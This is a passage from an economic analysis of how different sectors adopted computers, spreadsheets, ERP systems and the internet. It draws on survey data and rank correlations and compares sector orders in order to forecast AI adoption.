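Occupation was a better guide than sector to who used a computer, although the range of rates was similar for both. In 2003 rates ran from 11% to 81% across occupations and from 20% to 82% across sectors. A fairer comparison is how much of the variation among individual workers each grouping accounts for. This share would be 100% if a person's group told us for certain whether they used a computer, and zero if every group had the same rate. The Bureau's 2003 figures give about 24% for ten occupation groups and about 9% for fourteen sector groups, counting government and the self-employed as one group each. Kominski's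 figures for 1984 give about 14% and 6%. Occupation thus accounted for more than twice as much of the variation as sector in both years, but still left most of it unexplained.

Narrower sectors would show the order better than these broad ones. Autor and colleagues list legal services, dairy products and advertising among the industries where computer use had become especially common, and logging, taxicabs and bowling alleys among those where it remained rare. Most law offices are too small to have made full use of a mainframe, so their place near the top is a change from the earlier order. It also fits the occupational explanation, because almost everyone in a law office is a lawyer or a clerk.

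Kusmin compared how much occupation and industry contributed to the gap in computer use between urban and rural workers. In 1993, 48.7% of urban workers used a computer on the job, compared with 36.0% of rural workers. He estimated that differences in occupational mix accounted for 5.8 points of that 12.7-point gap, education for 2.6, and industrial mix for 1.0. His result is about places, and a sector's mix of industries cannot vary as a county's can, but it suggests that the kind of job mattered a good deal more than the kind of employer.

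The best evidence on spreadsheets in particular is from October 1997. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) reports, in *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*, that 77.5% of executives, administrators and managers, a group that includes accountants, used a computer at work, as did 77.6% of clerical staff. Among those who used one, 60% of the managers and 31% of the clerical staff used it for analysis or spreadsheets, or 47% of all managers and 24% of all clerical staff. An accountant in a building firm may well have been ahead of a bank clerk in using spreadsheets, even though banking was far ahead of construction in using computers.

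Only 9% of workers in farming, forestry and fishing used a computer in 1997. Among those who did, 35% used a spreadsheet, compared with 28% of computer users in technical, sales and clerical jobs, according to the Census Bureau's *Purpose of Computer Use at Work by People 18 Years and Over* (1999).

### Splitting a sector's rate

A sector's adoption rate is the average of its occupations' rates, weighted by its occupational mix, meaning the share of its staff in each occupation. The published tables for 2003 give rates by occupation and by sector, but not for each occupation within each sector, so the example below combines the actual national rates for each occupation with invented but plausible staff shares.

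| Occupation group | National rate of computer use, 2003 | Assumed share of construction staff | Assumed share of finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 80.8% | 15% | 35% |
| Sales | 59.7% | none | 25% |
| Office support | 73.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Construction trades | 18.9% | 75% | none |
| **Rate if everyone matched the national rate for their occupation** | | **33.6%** | **72.6%** |
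| **Actual rate** | | **28.1%** | **82.4%** |

For construction, the calculation is 0.15 × 80.8 + 0.10 × 73.5 + 0.75 × 18.9 = 33.6. Occupational mix alone would therefore put finance 39 points ahead. The actual gap was 54 points, so the other 15 come from differences in computer use within occupations. On these assumptions, computer use was about 10 points higher in finance than expected from its occupational mix, and about 5 points lower in construction.

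The split depends on the assumed shares. If managers made up 10% of construction staff instead of 15%, and tradespeople 80% instead of 75%, the sector's predicted rate would fall by 3 points and occupational mix would explain 42 points of the gap. The occupation groups are also broad. Sales includes both stockbrokers and supermarket cashiers, so some of the 10 points that seem to come from the finance sector itself probably reflect the kind of sales staff it employs. Most people in the construction trades work in the construction sector, so the data cannot show whether they used few computers because of their trade or because of their sector.

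The Bureau of Labor Statistics applied the same reasoning to government, where 69% of workers used a computer, compared with 54% in the private sector. It attributed part of the difference to occupation, since more than half of public-sector workers were managers or professionals, versus 31% of private employees.

### Working on a computer at home

The clearest sign of workers moving ahead of their employers is in the home section of the 1984 survey. Kominski's tables show that about 2.9 million adults used a home computer for job-related tasks, and some 640,000 of them had a job but did not use a computer there. That is a small number compared with the 24 million who used one at work, and a few of the 640,000 were probably self-employed people who did not think of their home as a workplace. But it is the nearest thing to a count of people who brought computers into their work without waiting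 for an employer.

The use of home computers for work varied much less across sectors than the use of computers at work. About 2.5% of people in finance did job-related work on a home computer, against 1.8% in construction, whereas the rate of computer use at work was eight times as high in finance as in construction. The services sector, which included schools, hospitals and law offices, had a higher rate of home use than finance, at about 3.3%. Rates still varied widely between occupations, from 6.2% of managers and professionals to 0.4% of service workers and machine operators.

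Income explains some of the pattern, because managers were better paid and could more easily afford a computer at home. The order of the middle sectors is uncertain, because the finance and construction figures are each based on roughly a hundred people.

Kusmin's data are also evidence against giving workers too much credit for the spread of personal computers. In nearly every major occupation, the self-employed used computers less than employees did in 1993. He suggests that employers may have required staff to learn, and that colleagues learned from one another. If individual initiative had been the main force by then, we would expect the self-employed to be ahead, since they were free to buy what they liked. Workers may have started the spread in some offices, but by the 1990s firms were driving much of it.

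### The missing first decade

No survey tracked spreadsheets by sector in their early years. Autor and colleagues found no comparable data on computer use at work before 1984, five years after VisiCalc appeared, and by then more than half of finance workers were using a computer. The 1984 interviewers did not ask what people used computers for at work. The Census Bureau's *Computer Use in the United States* for October 1989 has a table of uses by industry, but by then VisiCalc had been out for ten years and Lotus 1-2-3 for six. The later rounds don't give a clean series either, because the 2003 question combined spreadsheets with databases, so a bank teller who looked up an account could truthfully answer yes.

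Suppliers' records cannot fill the gap because they count copies sold rather than users, and they miss copied disks. Copying was a real problem because the VisiCalc version for the TRS-80 Model I, a popular home computer, had no copy protection. Sources also disagree about which software company was the largest in 1983. *VisiCalc 1979* names VisiCorp, the renamed Personal Software, while History of Information names Lotus.

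Esposito and Zhang (2026) calculate in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. Some of the rise in a sector's adoption rate must therefore have come from new firms that started with personal computers, rather than old firms that switched to them. The published survey tables do not separate the two.

Any adoption order for spreadsheets before 1989 is therefore an inference from occupations. Accountants, financial analysts and managers probably adopted them first wherever they worked, and sectors with many of these workers, such as finance and professional services, probably had the highest rates. The evidence is far too thin to establish the year in which a given sector took up spreadsheets.

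### Reading a sector ranking when workers adopt first

When individuals can adopt a technology on their own, a sector ranking largely reflects how many people in each sector do the kind of work it suits. Such a ranking can be stable because sectors keep similar occupations. Construction, for example, will still have few desk workers next decade. If finance led in both mainframes and personal computers, its repeated lead may partly reflect its number of desk workers rather than any special readiness among banks and insurers. A forecaster can allow for this by first predicting each sector's adoption rate from its occupational mix, as in the example above, and then treating only the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the sector's own lead or lag.

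A low adoption rate in a sector can also hide early users. In 1984 only 7% of construction workers used a computer, but the few managers and estimators who did may have been as advanced as their counterparts in banks. Ranking firms by head-office purchases would have missed those who bought their own computers, just as a company survey today can miss employees who use AI that their firm has not adopted.

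Widespread personal use of a technology doesn't show that a sector has reorganised around it. A furniture factory manager can plan her budget in VisiCalc while the factory handles its orders, stock records and payroll exactly as before.

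## Reconstructing the order for enterprise resource planning systems, 1990s to now

Unlike a spreadsheet, enterprise resource planning software takes over company routines such as taking orders, counting stock, scheduling production and billing customers. The company has to buy it because no employee can install it alone, so a sector's place in the order depends less on how many of its people work at desks. Large manufacturers led in the 1990s. Among European firms today, information and communication companies are first, manufacturers second and construction firms last, with finance in the middle in the only set of figures that includes it. Adoption varies more with firm size than with sector, so part of a sector's apparent lead comes from the size of its firms.

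### One order through four departments

Suppose a school orders 100 desks from a furniture factory, for delivery at the start of week 8. The sales clerk writes out the order and sends copies to the warehouse, the factory office and the accounts department, which each keep their own records. The warehouse has 30 desks but may have promised them to another customer. The factory office can't plan the other 70 until the warehouse answers, and the accounts department may notice only in week 7 that the school has not paid its last bill.

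With an ERP system, the clerk enters the order once, in a database that all departments share. The software checks the school's credit, reserves the 30 desks and schedules the other 70 for assembly in week 7. Those 70 need 280 legs. The factory has 100, and its supplier takes three weeks to deliver, so the software orders 180 legs at the start of week 4. When the lorry leaves, the software takes the desks out of the stock record, sends the invoice and enters the sale in the accounts. *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System* (Davenport, 1998) follows a similar order from a salesperson's laptop in Paris to a factory in Taiwan. The system it describes also adds the commission to the salesperson's pay.

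Departments that share one record must agree on when an order is firm, who may reserve stock and who may change a delivery date. One company in Davenport's article had always looked after its best customers by sending them goods allotted to other customers, but its new system was too rigid to allow this. A rule about reallocating goods affects sales, the warehouse and the accounts, so no single department head can settle it and senior management has to decide.

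The software also builds in assumptions about how a business works. Companies used to decide how they wanted to operate and then choose or rewrite a program to suit. With ERP, Davenport argues, the business usually has to change to fit the program. An executive at one customer of SAP, the German company that made the most widely adopted package, told him, "SAP isn't a software package; it's a way of doing business." SAP's package, R/3, had more than 3,000 tables of settings, and Dell spent more than a year going through them. If the settings did not cover something a company needed, it had to rewrite code or keep an old system alongside the new one.

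Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, report that a typical system cost about $15 million and took an average of 21 months to install. About 60% of the cost was for setting up, installing and customising the software. This work is co-invention on a far larger scale than copying a budget form into VisiCalc, and several departments have to do it at the same time. Mabert, Soni and Venkataramanan (2003), in *Enterprise resource planning*, studied 12 manufacturers and found that those that installed their systems on time and within budget had senior executives involved throughout.

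Companies that started early did not always get a useful system early. Dow Chemical spent seven years and close to half a billion dollars on a mainframe-based system, then decided to start again with a client/server version. A ranking by signing date would put Dow well ahead of a rival that waited and installed only the newer version.

### From parts lists to whole companies

Before ERP, factories used material requirements planning (MRP) programs to work out which parts they needed and when. These programs multiply the finished goods a factory has promised by the parts list, subtract the stock and count back from the delivery date. A later generation, MRP II, extended the planning to more of the factory's resources. Mabert and colleagues describe ERP as an extension of MRP II that adds functions such as personnel, quality control, maintenance and links with suppliers. Markus et al. (2000)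 likewise trace ERP to a base in manufacturing and finance. A factory that ran MRP already had machine-readable parts lists and stock counts when it bought an ERP system.

SAP's R/2 ran on mainframes, and its successor, R/3, ran on client/server networks. The company's sales rose from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997. Davenport reported that businesses worldwide were spending about $10 billion a year on enterprise resource planning systems, and probably as much again on consultants.

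The year-2000 problem also pushed companies to buy ERP systems. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900 and make errors in calculations that spanned the two centuries. Many companies replaced these programs with ERP instead of repairing them. Demand then cooled because so many had already bought. The deadline gave every firm with ageing software a reason to act in the same few years, however much it expected to gain from connecting its departments. The purchase dates therefore don't separate firms that wanted a better way to run a factory from firms that mainly wanted to get rid of an old payroll program.

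### Who bought in the 1990s

By 1998 about 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion had installed ERP. Davenport reported that almost every company in personal computers, semiconductors and petrochemicals was installing R/3, and that consumer goods companies were only slightly behind. All of these industries make physical products. Petrochemical companies exchanged data with one another so routinely that he thought a firm would struggle to survive without an ERP system. But Air Products and Chemicals, an industrial gas producer, studied what its competitors were installing and decided not to follow them, because the cost might have forced it to raise prices. Davenport's "almost every" is a well-informed observer's impression rather than a survey result.

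Hitt and colleagues had much better records. They matched SAP's list of every R/3 licence it sold through its American arm from 1986 to 1998 to the accounts of public companies, which gave them about 350 adopters. But they were studying ERP's effect on performance, so they adjusted for industry and did not rank sectors. Their records also covered only SAP's customers. They put SAP's share of the market among large firms at more than 75%, while Mabert and colleagues put its market share at about a third. The two figures may describe different markets, but if the lower one also applied to large firms, many companies in the comparison group were using a rival's system.

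SAP divided its software into modules that customers could switch on separately. The licence records show that more than 90% of adopters switched on the manufacturing modules along with those for finance and information systems. Even service companies in the sample used parts of the manufacturing software. SAP charged no extra licence fee for a module, so some firms may have switched on modules they barely needed.

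Mabert and colleagues wrote to 270 American companies in October 2000 and received 75 usable replies, from firms with 140 to 60,000 employees. They drew the 270 at random from a list of about 2,700 companies that already had ERP or were installing it, so the survey can show how adopters implemented ERP but not what share of manufacturers adopted it. *The impact of organization size on enterprise resource planning (ERP) implementations* (2003), by the same researchers, calls ERP pervasive in American manufacturing.

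Olhager and Selldin (2003) found that 83.6% of the Swedish manufacturers that answered their survey had ERP or were installing it. In official surveys from 2009 to 2014, the share of Swedish manufacturers using ERP was between 48% and 63% (DBnomics, *Share of enterprises that use ERP software by industrial classification*). The official figures are probably lower because those surveys include many more small firms, and because manufacturers that run ERP are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. A fifth or more of the country's manufacturers are unlikely to have given up their systems in between.

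Among large firms in the 1990s, the rough order of adoption was therefore makers of computers, chips and petrochemicals, then consumer goods companies, then other manufacturers. Large retailers, utilities and banks probably came later, but these sources don't show in what order.

### Sector rankings since 2009

Official surveys have since filled some of the gap. Eurostat's *E-business integration* (2024) covers firms with at least ten workers, and the 2023 round sampled 150,400 of the 1.47 million such firms in the European Union. The Eurostat data omit finance and farming. The Swedish surveys include finance, so the table shows both sources.

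| Sector | Sweden, average of surveys from 2009 to 2014 | EU, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 46% | 60.5% |
| Manufacturing | 56% | 53.6% |
| Electricity and gas (Sweden: energy and recycling) | 41% | 50.3% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 49.7% |
| Real estate | 35% | 49.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 31%, including administrative services | 45.4% |
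| Administrative services | see row above | 33% to 40% |
| Transport and storage | 24% | 33% to 40% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 15% | 33% to 40% |
| Construction | 22% | 33.0% |
| Finance and insurance | 37% | not covered |
| All sectors covered | 38% | 43.3% |

The Swedish sector figures have margins of error of 3 to 8 percentage points, so sectors ranked next to each other could easily swap places. The figure for real estate ranged from 17% to 50% over the period. Manufacturing's 34-point lead over construction is much too large to be explained by sampling error.

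Finance, which led in both mainframes and personal computers, was no better than average at adopting ERP in Sweden. One small country is weak evidence for a change of this size, but the result makes sense. Banks have no warehouses or assembly lines, and by the 1990s they had used their own software for accounts and payments for decades. Davenport notes that companies leave out a module when they already have a serviceable system or don't need one. A bank could leave out modules for both reasons and still buy the ones for its ledger and personnel.

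Giannakouris and Smihily (2013), in *Enterprises making slow progress in adopting ICT for e-business integration*, warn that understanding of the term "ERP" may differ between countries. They report that Germany's rate fell from 29% in 2010 to 24% in 2012, which is hard to believe because ERP systems take years to install. The 2012 survey therefore also asked what happened to sales orders after they arrived. Across the EU, 33% of firms passed them automatically to accounts, 24% to stock management, 24% to production and 21% to distribution. Wholesalers and retailers were especially likely to link orders to stock management. That year 22% of firms said they used ERP, about half the share in 2023. Only a small part of the rise is due to Britain, where the rate was 9%, leaving the EU.

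### Software for customers and for analysis

Eurostat also tracks customer relationship management (CRM) software, which records a firm's dealings with each customer, and business intelligence (BI) software, which turns data from the firm's other systems into reports and charts. In 2023, 25.8% of EU firms used CRM and 15.3% used BI. Information and communication firms had the highest rates, at 60.6% for CRM and 37.3% for BI, and construction firms had the lowest, at 13.1% and 5.4%. Information and communication firms were 1.8 times as likely as construction firms to use ERP, but 4.6 times as likely to use CRM and nearly seven times as likely to use BI.

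The sectors between them changed rank more from one type of software to another. Giannakouris and Smihily found that 33% of firms in the accommodation sector used CRM in 2012, compared with 26% of all firms. Hotels have many guests to keep track of but little to manufacture, and they are well below average on ERP. Manufacturing ranked above only construction, transport and administrative services on CRM. Transport firms are near the bottom on both ERP and CRM, but 21% of them, the highest rate of any sector, shared supply-chain information electronically with their customers, who want to know where their deliveries are.

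### How firm size can pass for a sector effect

Use of these systems differs more by firm size than by sector in any of these rankings. Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* reports that 41% of small firms (10 to 49 workers) used ERP, against 89% of large ones (250 or more). The shares were 25% and 65% for CRM, and 11% and 69% for BI. The gap between small and large firms closes slowly. Giannakouris and Smihily report that 44% of medium-sized firms used ERP in 2012, a level that small firms had not quite reached by 2025.

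The size gap was much the same in Bulgaria, where few firms use ERP. In 2025, 22.5% of small Bulgarian firms and 73.7% of large ones used it, according to *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises*, from Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute. A large Bulgarian firm was therefore more likely to use ERP than the average Danish firm was in 2023 (67.3%), although Denmark had the highest rate in the EU.

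Large firms adopt ERP first because they can spread its fixed costs over more orders. A sector with many large firms will have a high adoption rate even if its firms are no more likely to adopt ERP than others of the same size. The example below uses Eurostat's EU-wide rates for 2023 and invented but plausible mixes of firm sizes. Eurostat gives the rates for small and large firms, and the rate for medium-sized firms can be calculated from the overall rate and the number of firms in each size class.

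| | Small | Medium | Large | ERP rate that size alone would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-wide rate of ERP use, 2023 | 37.9% | about 66% | 86.3% | |
| Assumed mix of building firms | 92% | 7% | 1% | 40% |
| Assumed mix of manufacturers | 70% | 24% | 6% | 48% |

The figure for manufacturers is 0.70 × 37.9 + 0.24 × 66 + 0.06 × 86.3, or about 48%. Size alone would put manufacturers 7 points ahead of builders. The actual gap was nearly 21 points, so on these assumptions size accounts for about a third of it.

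Two comparisons need no assumptions about each sector's mix of firm sizes. Construction's actual rate, 33%, was lower than the EU rate for small firms, so the sector would lag even if all its firms were small. For firm size alone to explain the 60.5% rate in information and communication, about four-fifths of that sector's firms would have to be medium-sized, compared with 14% of all firms.

Sector also affects the EU-wide adoption rates by firm size. If many large firms are manufacturers, some of the apparent effect of size is an effect of sector. Figures from INE, Spain's statistics office, let us compare firms of the same size across sectors. Among medium-sized Spanish firms, 78.2% used ERP, compared with 79.3% in a group of manufacturers that includes makers of food, textiles, wood and paper products. Among large firms, the figures were 90.8% and 92.3%. At these sizes, light manufacturers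 were barely ahead of firms overall. The tables word the question slightly differently and may come from different years. If the manufacturing table is the older one, the true lead is larger. Manufacturing may also have a real lead among small firms, which are most of the total.

In the 2023 survey, 43% of firms had ERP. If small, medium and large firms had on average 20, 100 and 1,000 workers, the firms with ERP would have employed about 68% of the workers covered. A comparison of ERP ranks with AI ranks therefore needs to use the same weighting for both.

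### Why manufacturing does better here than with office tools

Manufacturing ranked well behind finance in the household surveys of computer use, partly because machinists who didn't use computers lowered its share of users. Surveys of firms count a factory with ERP as a user however many of its staff log in. Part of manufacturing's rise therefore comes from a change in what the surveys count.

Manufacturers' lead in adopting ERP also has to do with the work itself. When a factory takes an order for school desks, it has to update records of stock, parts, machine time, deliveries and payments, and a mistake in any of them can hold up the others. A law office that takes on a new client has far fewer records to coordinate. Vendors also built ERP out of factory planning software, so it was closer to what factories already did. Wholesalers and retailers have stock but usually no assembly, which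 may be why they come fairly close behind.

Information and communication firms probably lead for a different reason, their IT staff. Giannakouris and Smihily found that 70% of these firms employed IT specialists in 2012, compared with 21% of all firms and 12% of construction firms. Most builders lack that help, and a parts list is also less useful to them, since a firm that builds a school one year and a warehouse the next can reuse little of it.

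## Testing whether the same sectors lead each time

A sector's rank in the adoption order usually changes little over ten years but a good deal over forty. From mainframes to the internet, the sectors near the top and bottom mostly stayed there, while those in the middle changed places so often that their old ranks are little use for forecasting. Heavy users of one kind of computer were sometimes slow to adopt the next, but they tended to catch up within a few years.

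### Putting a number on agreement

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings of the same sectors are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference between each sector's two ranks, called d, square it, and add up the squares. Then put the total, Σd², into this formula, where n is the number of sectors:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

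Squaring makes one large move count for more than several small ones. A sector that moves four places adds 16 to the total, while four sectors that each move one place together add 4.

The table below ranks five sectors from the earlier sections by computers per worker in the United States in 1970 and by the share of Swedish firms using ERP between 2009 and 2014.

| Sector | Rank by computers, 1970 | Rank by ERP, 2009–2014 | d | d² |
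|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Manufacturing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transport and utilities (Sweden: transport only) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Construction | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **10** |

The correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5. The same calculation for 1970 and 1984, using the share of workers who used a computer in 1984, gives 0.9, because the only change in the ranking was that transport and utilities moved just ahead of manufacturing. The correlation between the 1984 and ERP rankings is only 0.2.

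Five sectors are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 27 of those rankings match the 1970 ranking at least as well as the ERP ranking does. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.5 or more over a fifth of the time.

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25%. From the correlation and the number of sectors, we can also calculate how many places a typical sector moved between the two rankings, measured as the square root of the average squared change in rank.

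### Electricity and steam in manufacturing

Jovanovic and Rousseau made the longest comparisons, covering electricity, steam and computing. They ranked 15 branches of American manufacturing by the share of their horsepower that came from electric motors, in seven years from 1889 to 1954, and by the share that came from steam engines and turbines, from 1899 to 1939. For computing, they ranked 62 sectors of the whole economy by the share of their capital stock made up of computer equipment and software, from 1961 to 2001. The last three columns below are calculated from their correlations.

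| Ranking | Years compared | Rank correlation | Variation in ranks accounted for | Typical move, in places | Typical move if the order were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 15 sectors | 1889 and 1899 | 0.707 | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| Electricity, 15 sectors | 1889 and 1954 | 0.804 | 65% | 3 | 6 |
| Steam, 15 sectors | 1899 and 1939 | 0.261 | 7% | 5 | 6 |
| Computing, 62 sectors | 1991 and 2001 | 0.909 | 83% | 8 | 25 |
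| Computing, 62 sectors | 1961 and 2001 | 0.559 | 31% | 17 | 25 |

The 1889 order for electricity matched the 1954 order (a correlation of 0.804) better than the 1899 order. This is probably chance, since the 1889 order's correlations with the other five years were between 0.486 and 0.707. Electricity supplied less than 1% of the power in the median branch in 1889, so a few motors could change a branch's rank. The 1939 ranking is also out of line, since the 1929 order agrees better with 1954 (0.893) than with 1939 (0.807). This is a good reason not to rely on a ranking from any single year.

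The horsepower figures also give equal weight to very different kinds of adoption. Many New England textile mills adopted electricity by replacing the steam engine with a motor and keeping the shafts that drove their looms. Such a mill could rank as high as a factory that had rebuilt its production around electric machines.

The ranking of sectors by steam use nearly disappeared in forty years. The correlation between the earlier and later rankings was 0.261, and with 15 sectors a random shuffle would produce one at least that high about one time in six. Steam use was declining, and the sectors that had relied on it heavily were mostly the ones that switched to electricity fastest, including rubber, primary metals and non-electric machinery. This is partly because a sector that got most of its power from steam had more to convert than one that still used water wheels. A ranking by use of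 a declining technology can therefore mislead, because late in the decline the heaviest users are the sectors that have not yet switched.

### Forty years of computing capital

The correlation of 0.559 between 1961 and 2001 comes closest to testing whether the same sectors led across generations of computing. Computing capital meant mainframes and related equipment in 1961, but by 2001 it meant personal computers, server networks and packaged software such as ERP. A sector could keep its place only by also investing in what replaced the mainframe. The correlation of 0.909 for the 1990s is an easier test, since most sectors already had personal computers in 1991.

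The correlation between sectors' ranks in 1961 and 2001 is 0.559, so the 1961 order accounts for only about 31% of the variation in 2001 ranks. A typical sector moved 17 places out of 62, compared with 25 if the order had been random. This is still much better than chance, since a random shuffle of 62 sectors would give a correlation above 0.25 only about one time in forty.

The order of sectors also became more stable. The correlation between the order at the start and end of each decade rose from 0.650 in the 1960s to 0.806 in the 1970s, 0.847 in the 1980s and 0.909 in the 1990s. The 1971 order predicted the 2001 order better (with a correlation of 0.682) than the 1961 order did, although both predate the personal computer.

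If each decade's changes had been independent of earlier changes, these four correlations would roughly multiply, and the correlation between 1961 and 2001 would be only about 0.40. The actual figure is higher, so sectors that lost ground in one decade tended to regain some of it later. For electricity, the same calculation gives 0.30, while the actual correlation is 0.804. For steam, it gives 0.43, but the actual correlation is 0.261 because the branches leaving steam kept moving in the same direction. In electricity and computing, sectors seem to have returned towards their usual places because of something lasting about them, probably the kind of work they do. Measurement errors in any one year would also produce some of this pattern.

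Sectors with a lot of other equipment, like the hypothetical parcel carriers in the first section, also rank low when adoption is measured as computers' share of capital. This bias persists over time. A pipeline company will still own its pipes forty years later, so some of the ranking's stability comes from other equipment rather than from computers.

Combining every kind of computing in one figure can also hide changes in the adoption order, which would make the forty-year correlation too high. A sector that was early with mainframes, late with personal computers and early with packaged software might hardly change rank, even though its place in the adoption order changed twice. But the median sector did not reach a 1% computing share until 1971, so small purchases decided many of the 1961 ranks, which probably makes the correlation too low. It's hard to say which error is larger. Studies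 of particular technology changes avoid the problem of combining different kinds of computing.

### From mainframes to client/server

Bresnahan and Greenstein's study of 12,545 mainframe sites covers one such change, the move to client/server computing between 1989 and 1994. The order in which industries moved was nearly the reverse of the order in which office computing had spread. Industries that both started and finished early included oil and gas, chemicals, computers, electrical equipment, instruments and electric utilities. Those that did both late included banks, other lenders, insurers, insurance and property brokers, business services, and state and local government.

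The authors explain this by co-invention. Suppose an aircraft maker uses its mainframe to simulate airflow over a wing, and a bank uses its mainframe to run cash machines. The aircraft maker's engineers can copy the program to a workstation, check that it gives the same answer, and stop using the mainframe. The bank uses the same account records for its cash machines, tellers, monthly statements and call staff. If it moves one of these operations to new computers, the others still need the same balances, so it may have to run both systems for months while it rewrites programs and retrains staff.

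The data fit this explanation. A site where a quarter of the main programs were scientific started about 13% sooner than a similar site with none. Scientific sites started more than 25% sooner than those that ran standard business programs or had built complex systems of their own. Bresnahan and Greenstein classed about 20% of the sites as a vanguard, mostly in science and engineering industries, and about 45% as a rearguard in which the cost of reorganising was the main obstacle.

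They conclude that the order of adoption depended on the costs of co-invention rather than the benefits. They believe the sites with the most to gain in the long run were among the slowest. As a result, late movers learned less than they might have from early ones, since an engineer's experience of moving a simulation does little to help a bank.

Since all these sites were already heavy computer users, a late move did not put banks behind builders.

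### When old systems help and when they hinder

Banks were behind publishers in adopting the internet in the late 1990s. In *The Corporate Digital Divide*, Forman (2002) used 1998 data on 8,388 American organisations in finance, property, business services, engineering and publishing. Three-quarters had basic internet access, and 28% used the internet for electronic commerce or similar dealings with customers and suppliers. Banks and savings institutions were less likely to have either than printers and publishers of similar size and technical standing. Forman attributes this to banks' need for secure and reliable transactions, which early internet technology did not offer. Publishers were among the heaviest internet users at the time, so this does not mean that banks had fallen behind the economy as a whole.

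The study's findings about older equipment are more useful. By then, many firms had moved to client/server networks, which the internet extended. Forman estimates that an organisation that ran all its larger programs over a local network was about 25 percentage points more likely to have internet access than one that ran none of them that way. It was also 21 points more likely to have an intranet, a private network built on internet standards. Owning mainframes made no measurable difference.

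Some network investments partly hindered adoption. NetWare, Novell's product for sharing files between office computers, used methods that could be incompatible with the internet's. Organisations with NetWare tended to have skilled technical staff, which made adoption more likely, but the more of their work ran over the network, the more they had to change. On balance, NetWare made internet access more likely for 97% of the organisations and an intranet more likely for 73%. It reduced the likelihood only for those with the most elaborate networks.

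Bresnahan and Greenstein found something similar among mainframe users. Sites that relied on software from their mainframe's maker were slower to start the move, but they were not clearly slower to finish it, because the makers rewrote their main programs for the new machines. Software from small independent suppliers caused longer delays. Many of these suppliers served markets too small to justify a rewrite, so their customers had to find or write a replacement.

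Skills, networks and procedures designed for computers carry over from one technology to the next, while custom programs and one supplier's standards usually do not. Leading sectors have more of both, so we expect their lead to shrink when a new kind of system arrives and recover as they finish replacing their old programs.

### The internet in 2000

Banks and insurers did recover by the end of 2000, according to the survey of 86,879 American business establishments with at least 100 employees. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) counted an establishment as an advanced user if it had at least two substantial projects, such as internet-based ERP, purchasing or customer service. They estimate that 88.6% of American establishments of this size used the internet for basic purposes, such as email and browsing, and 12.6% were advanced users. The table shows some of their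 23 industry groups.

| Industry group | Basic use | Advanced use |
|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters and holding companies | 97.2% | 27.9% |
| Media, telecommunications and data processing | 99.1% | 26.8% |
| Utilities | 99.0% | 21.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 97.8% | 19.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Wholesale trade | 95.8% | 17.2% |
| Makers of metals, machinery, electronics and vehicles | 97.8% | 15.7% |
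| Transport | 92.0% | 12.0% |
| Health care and social assistance | 94.1% | 9.8% |
| Construction | 95.9% | 9.4% |

Basic use was between 92% and just over 99% in 17 of the 23 groups, so ranks within that range mean little. The highest rate of advanced use was more than four times the lowest. The two rankings still agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. Construction is the largest exception, ranking eighth in basic use and twenty-first in advanced use. So large building firms adopted email easily but seldom rebuilt their work around the internet.

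We can also combine the groups into the five sectors of the worked example, counting each surveyed establishment once. Advanced use is then about 20% in finance, 16% in transport, utilities and communications, 15% in manufacturing, 11% in trade and 9% in construction. The sectors ranked in the same order for workers' computer use in 1984. If we leave out communications, the transport and utilities sector falls just behind manufacturing, which gives the 1970 order.

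Forman and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, using the historian James Cortada's list of the industries that led in computing around 1980, and concluded that the leaders and laggards were largely the same. When we match each of Cortada's 13 leading industries to the closest category in the survey, 11 are above the average rate of advanced use, with electronics (23.5%), telecommunications (21.7%) and utilities (21.1%) among the highest. Railroads, at 12.4%, and rubber and plastics, which includes tyres, at 12.0%, are just below average.

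Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *Which Industries Use the Internet?*, name water transport and warehousing as new leaders. They explain that the internet helped businesses that depend on moving goods, which had found it hard to coordinate shipments electronically. The evidence for these two industries is weak. Water transport's 23.6% comes from only 40 establishments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 35%. Warehousing and storage, at 13.7%, was barely above average. Wholesale trade is a much better example of an industry that rose. It was a low user in the period Cortada covers, and its 17.2% comes from more than 5,000 establishments.

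Advanced use also varies widely within the broad groups. In retail, 25.6% of electronics and appliance shops and 21.2% of mail-order and other non-store sellers were advanced users, compared with 4.6% of food shops, so a single rank for retail would describe none of them well.

Location explains much less of the adoption order. Big cities led in advanced use mainly because of the industries concentrated there. In Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2004), *City or Country*, the gap between larger cities and rural areas shrinks to about one percentage point among establishments of similar size in the same industry.

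How closely the old and new leaders match depends on how adoption is measured. Across 43 industries, the rank correlation between advanced internet use and investment in computers and communications, measured at about the same time, was only 0.34. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a higher correlation, 0.559, between computing shares forty years apart. A forecaster who ranks sectors by past spending on computers and checks the ranking against a survey of AI use should expect many errors just because the measures differ.

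### Which parts of the order persist

A sector's later rank is easier to predict if it starts near the top or bottom than if it starts in the middle. If computing use follows a bell curve across sectors, a forty-year correlation of 0.559 implies that about half of the sectors in the top quarter in 1961 were still there in 2001, while about one in twenty had fallen to the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter would be equally stable. Fewer than a third of the sectors in each middle quarter would have stayed there, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

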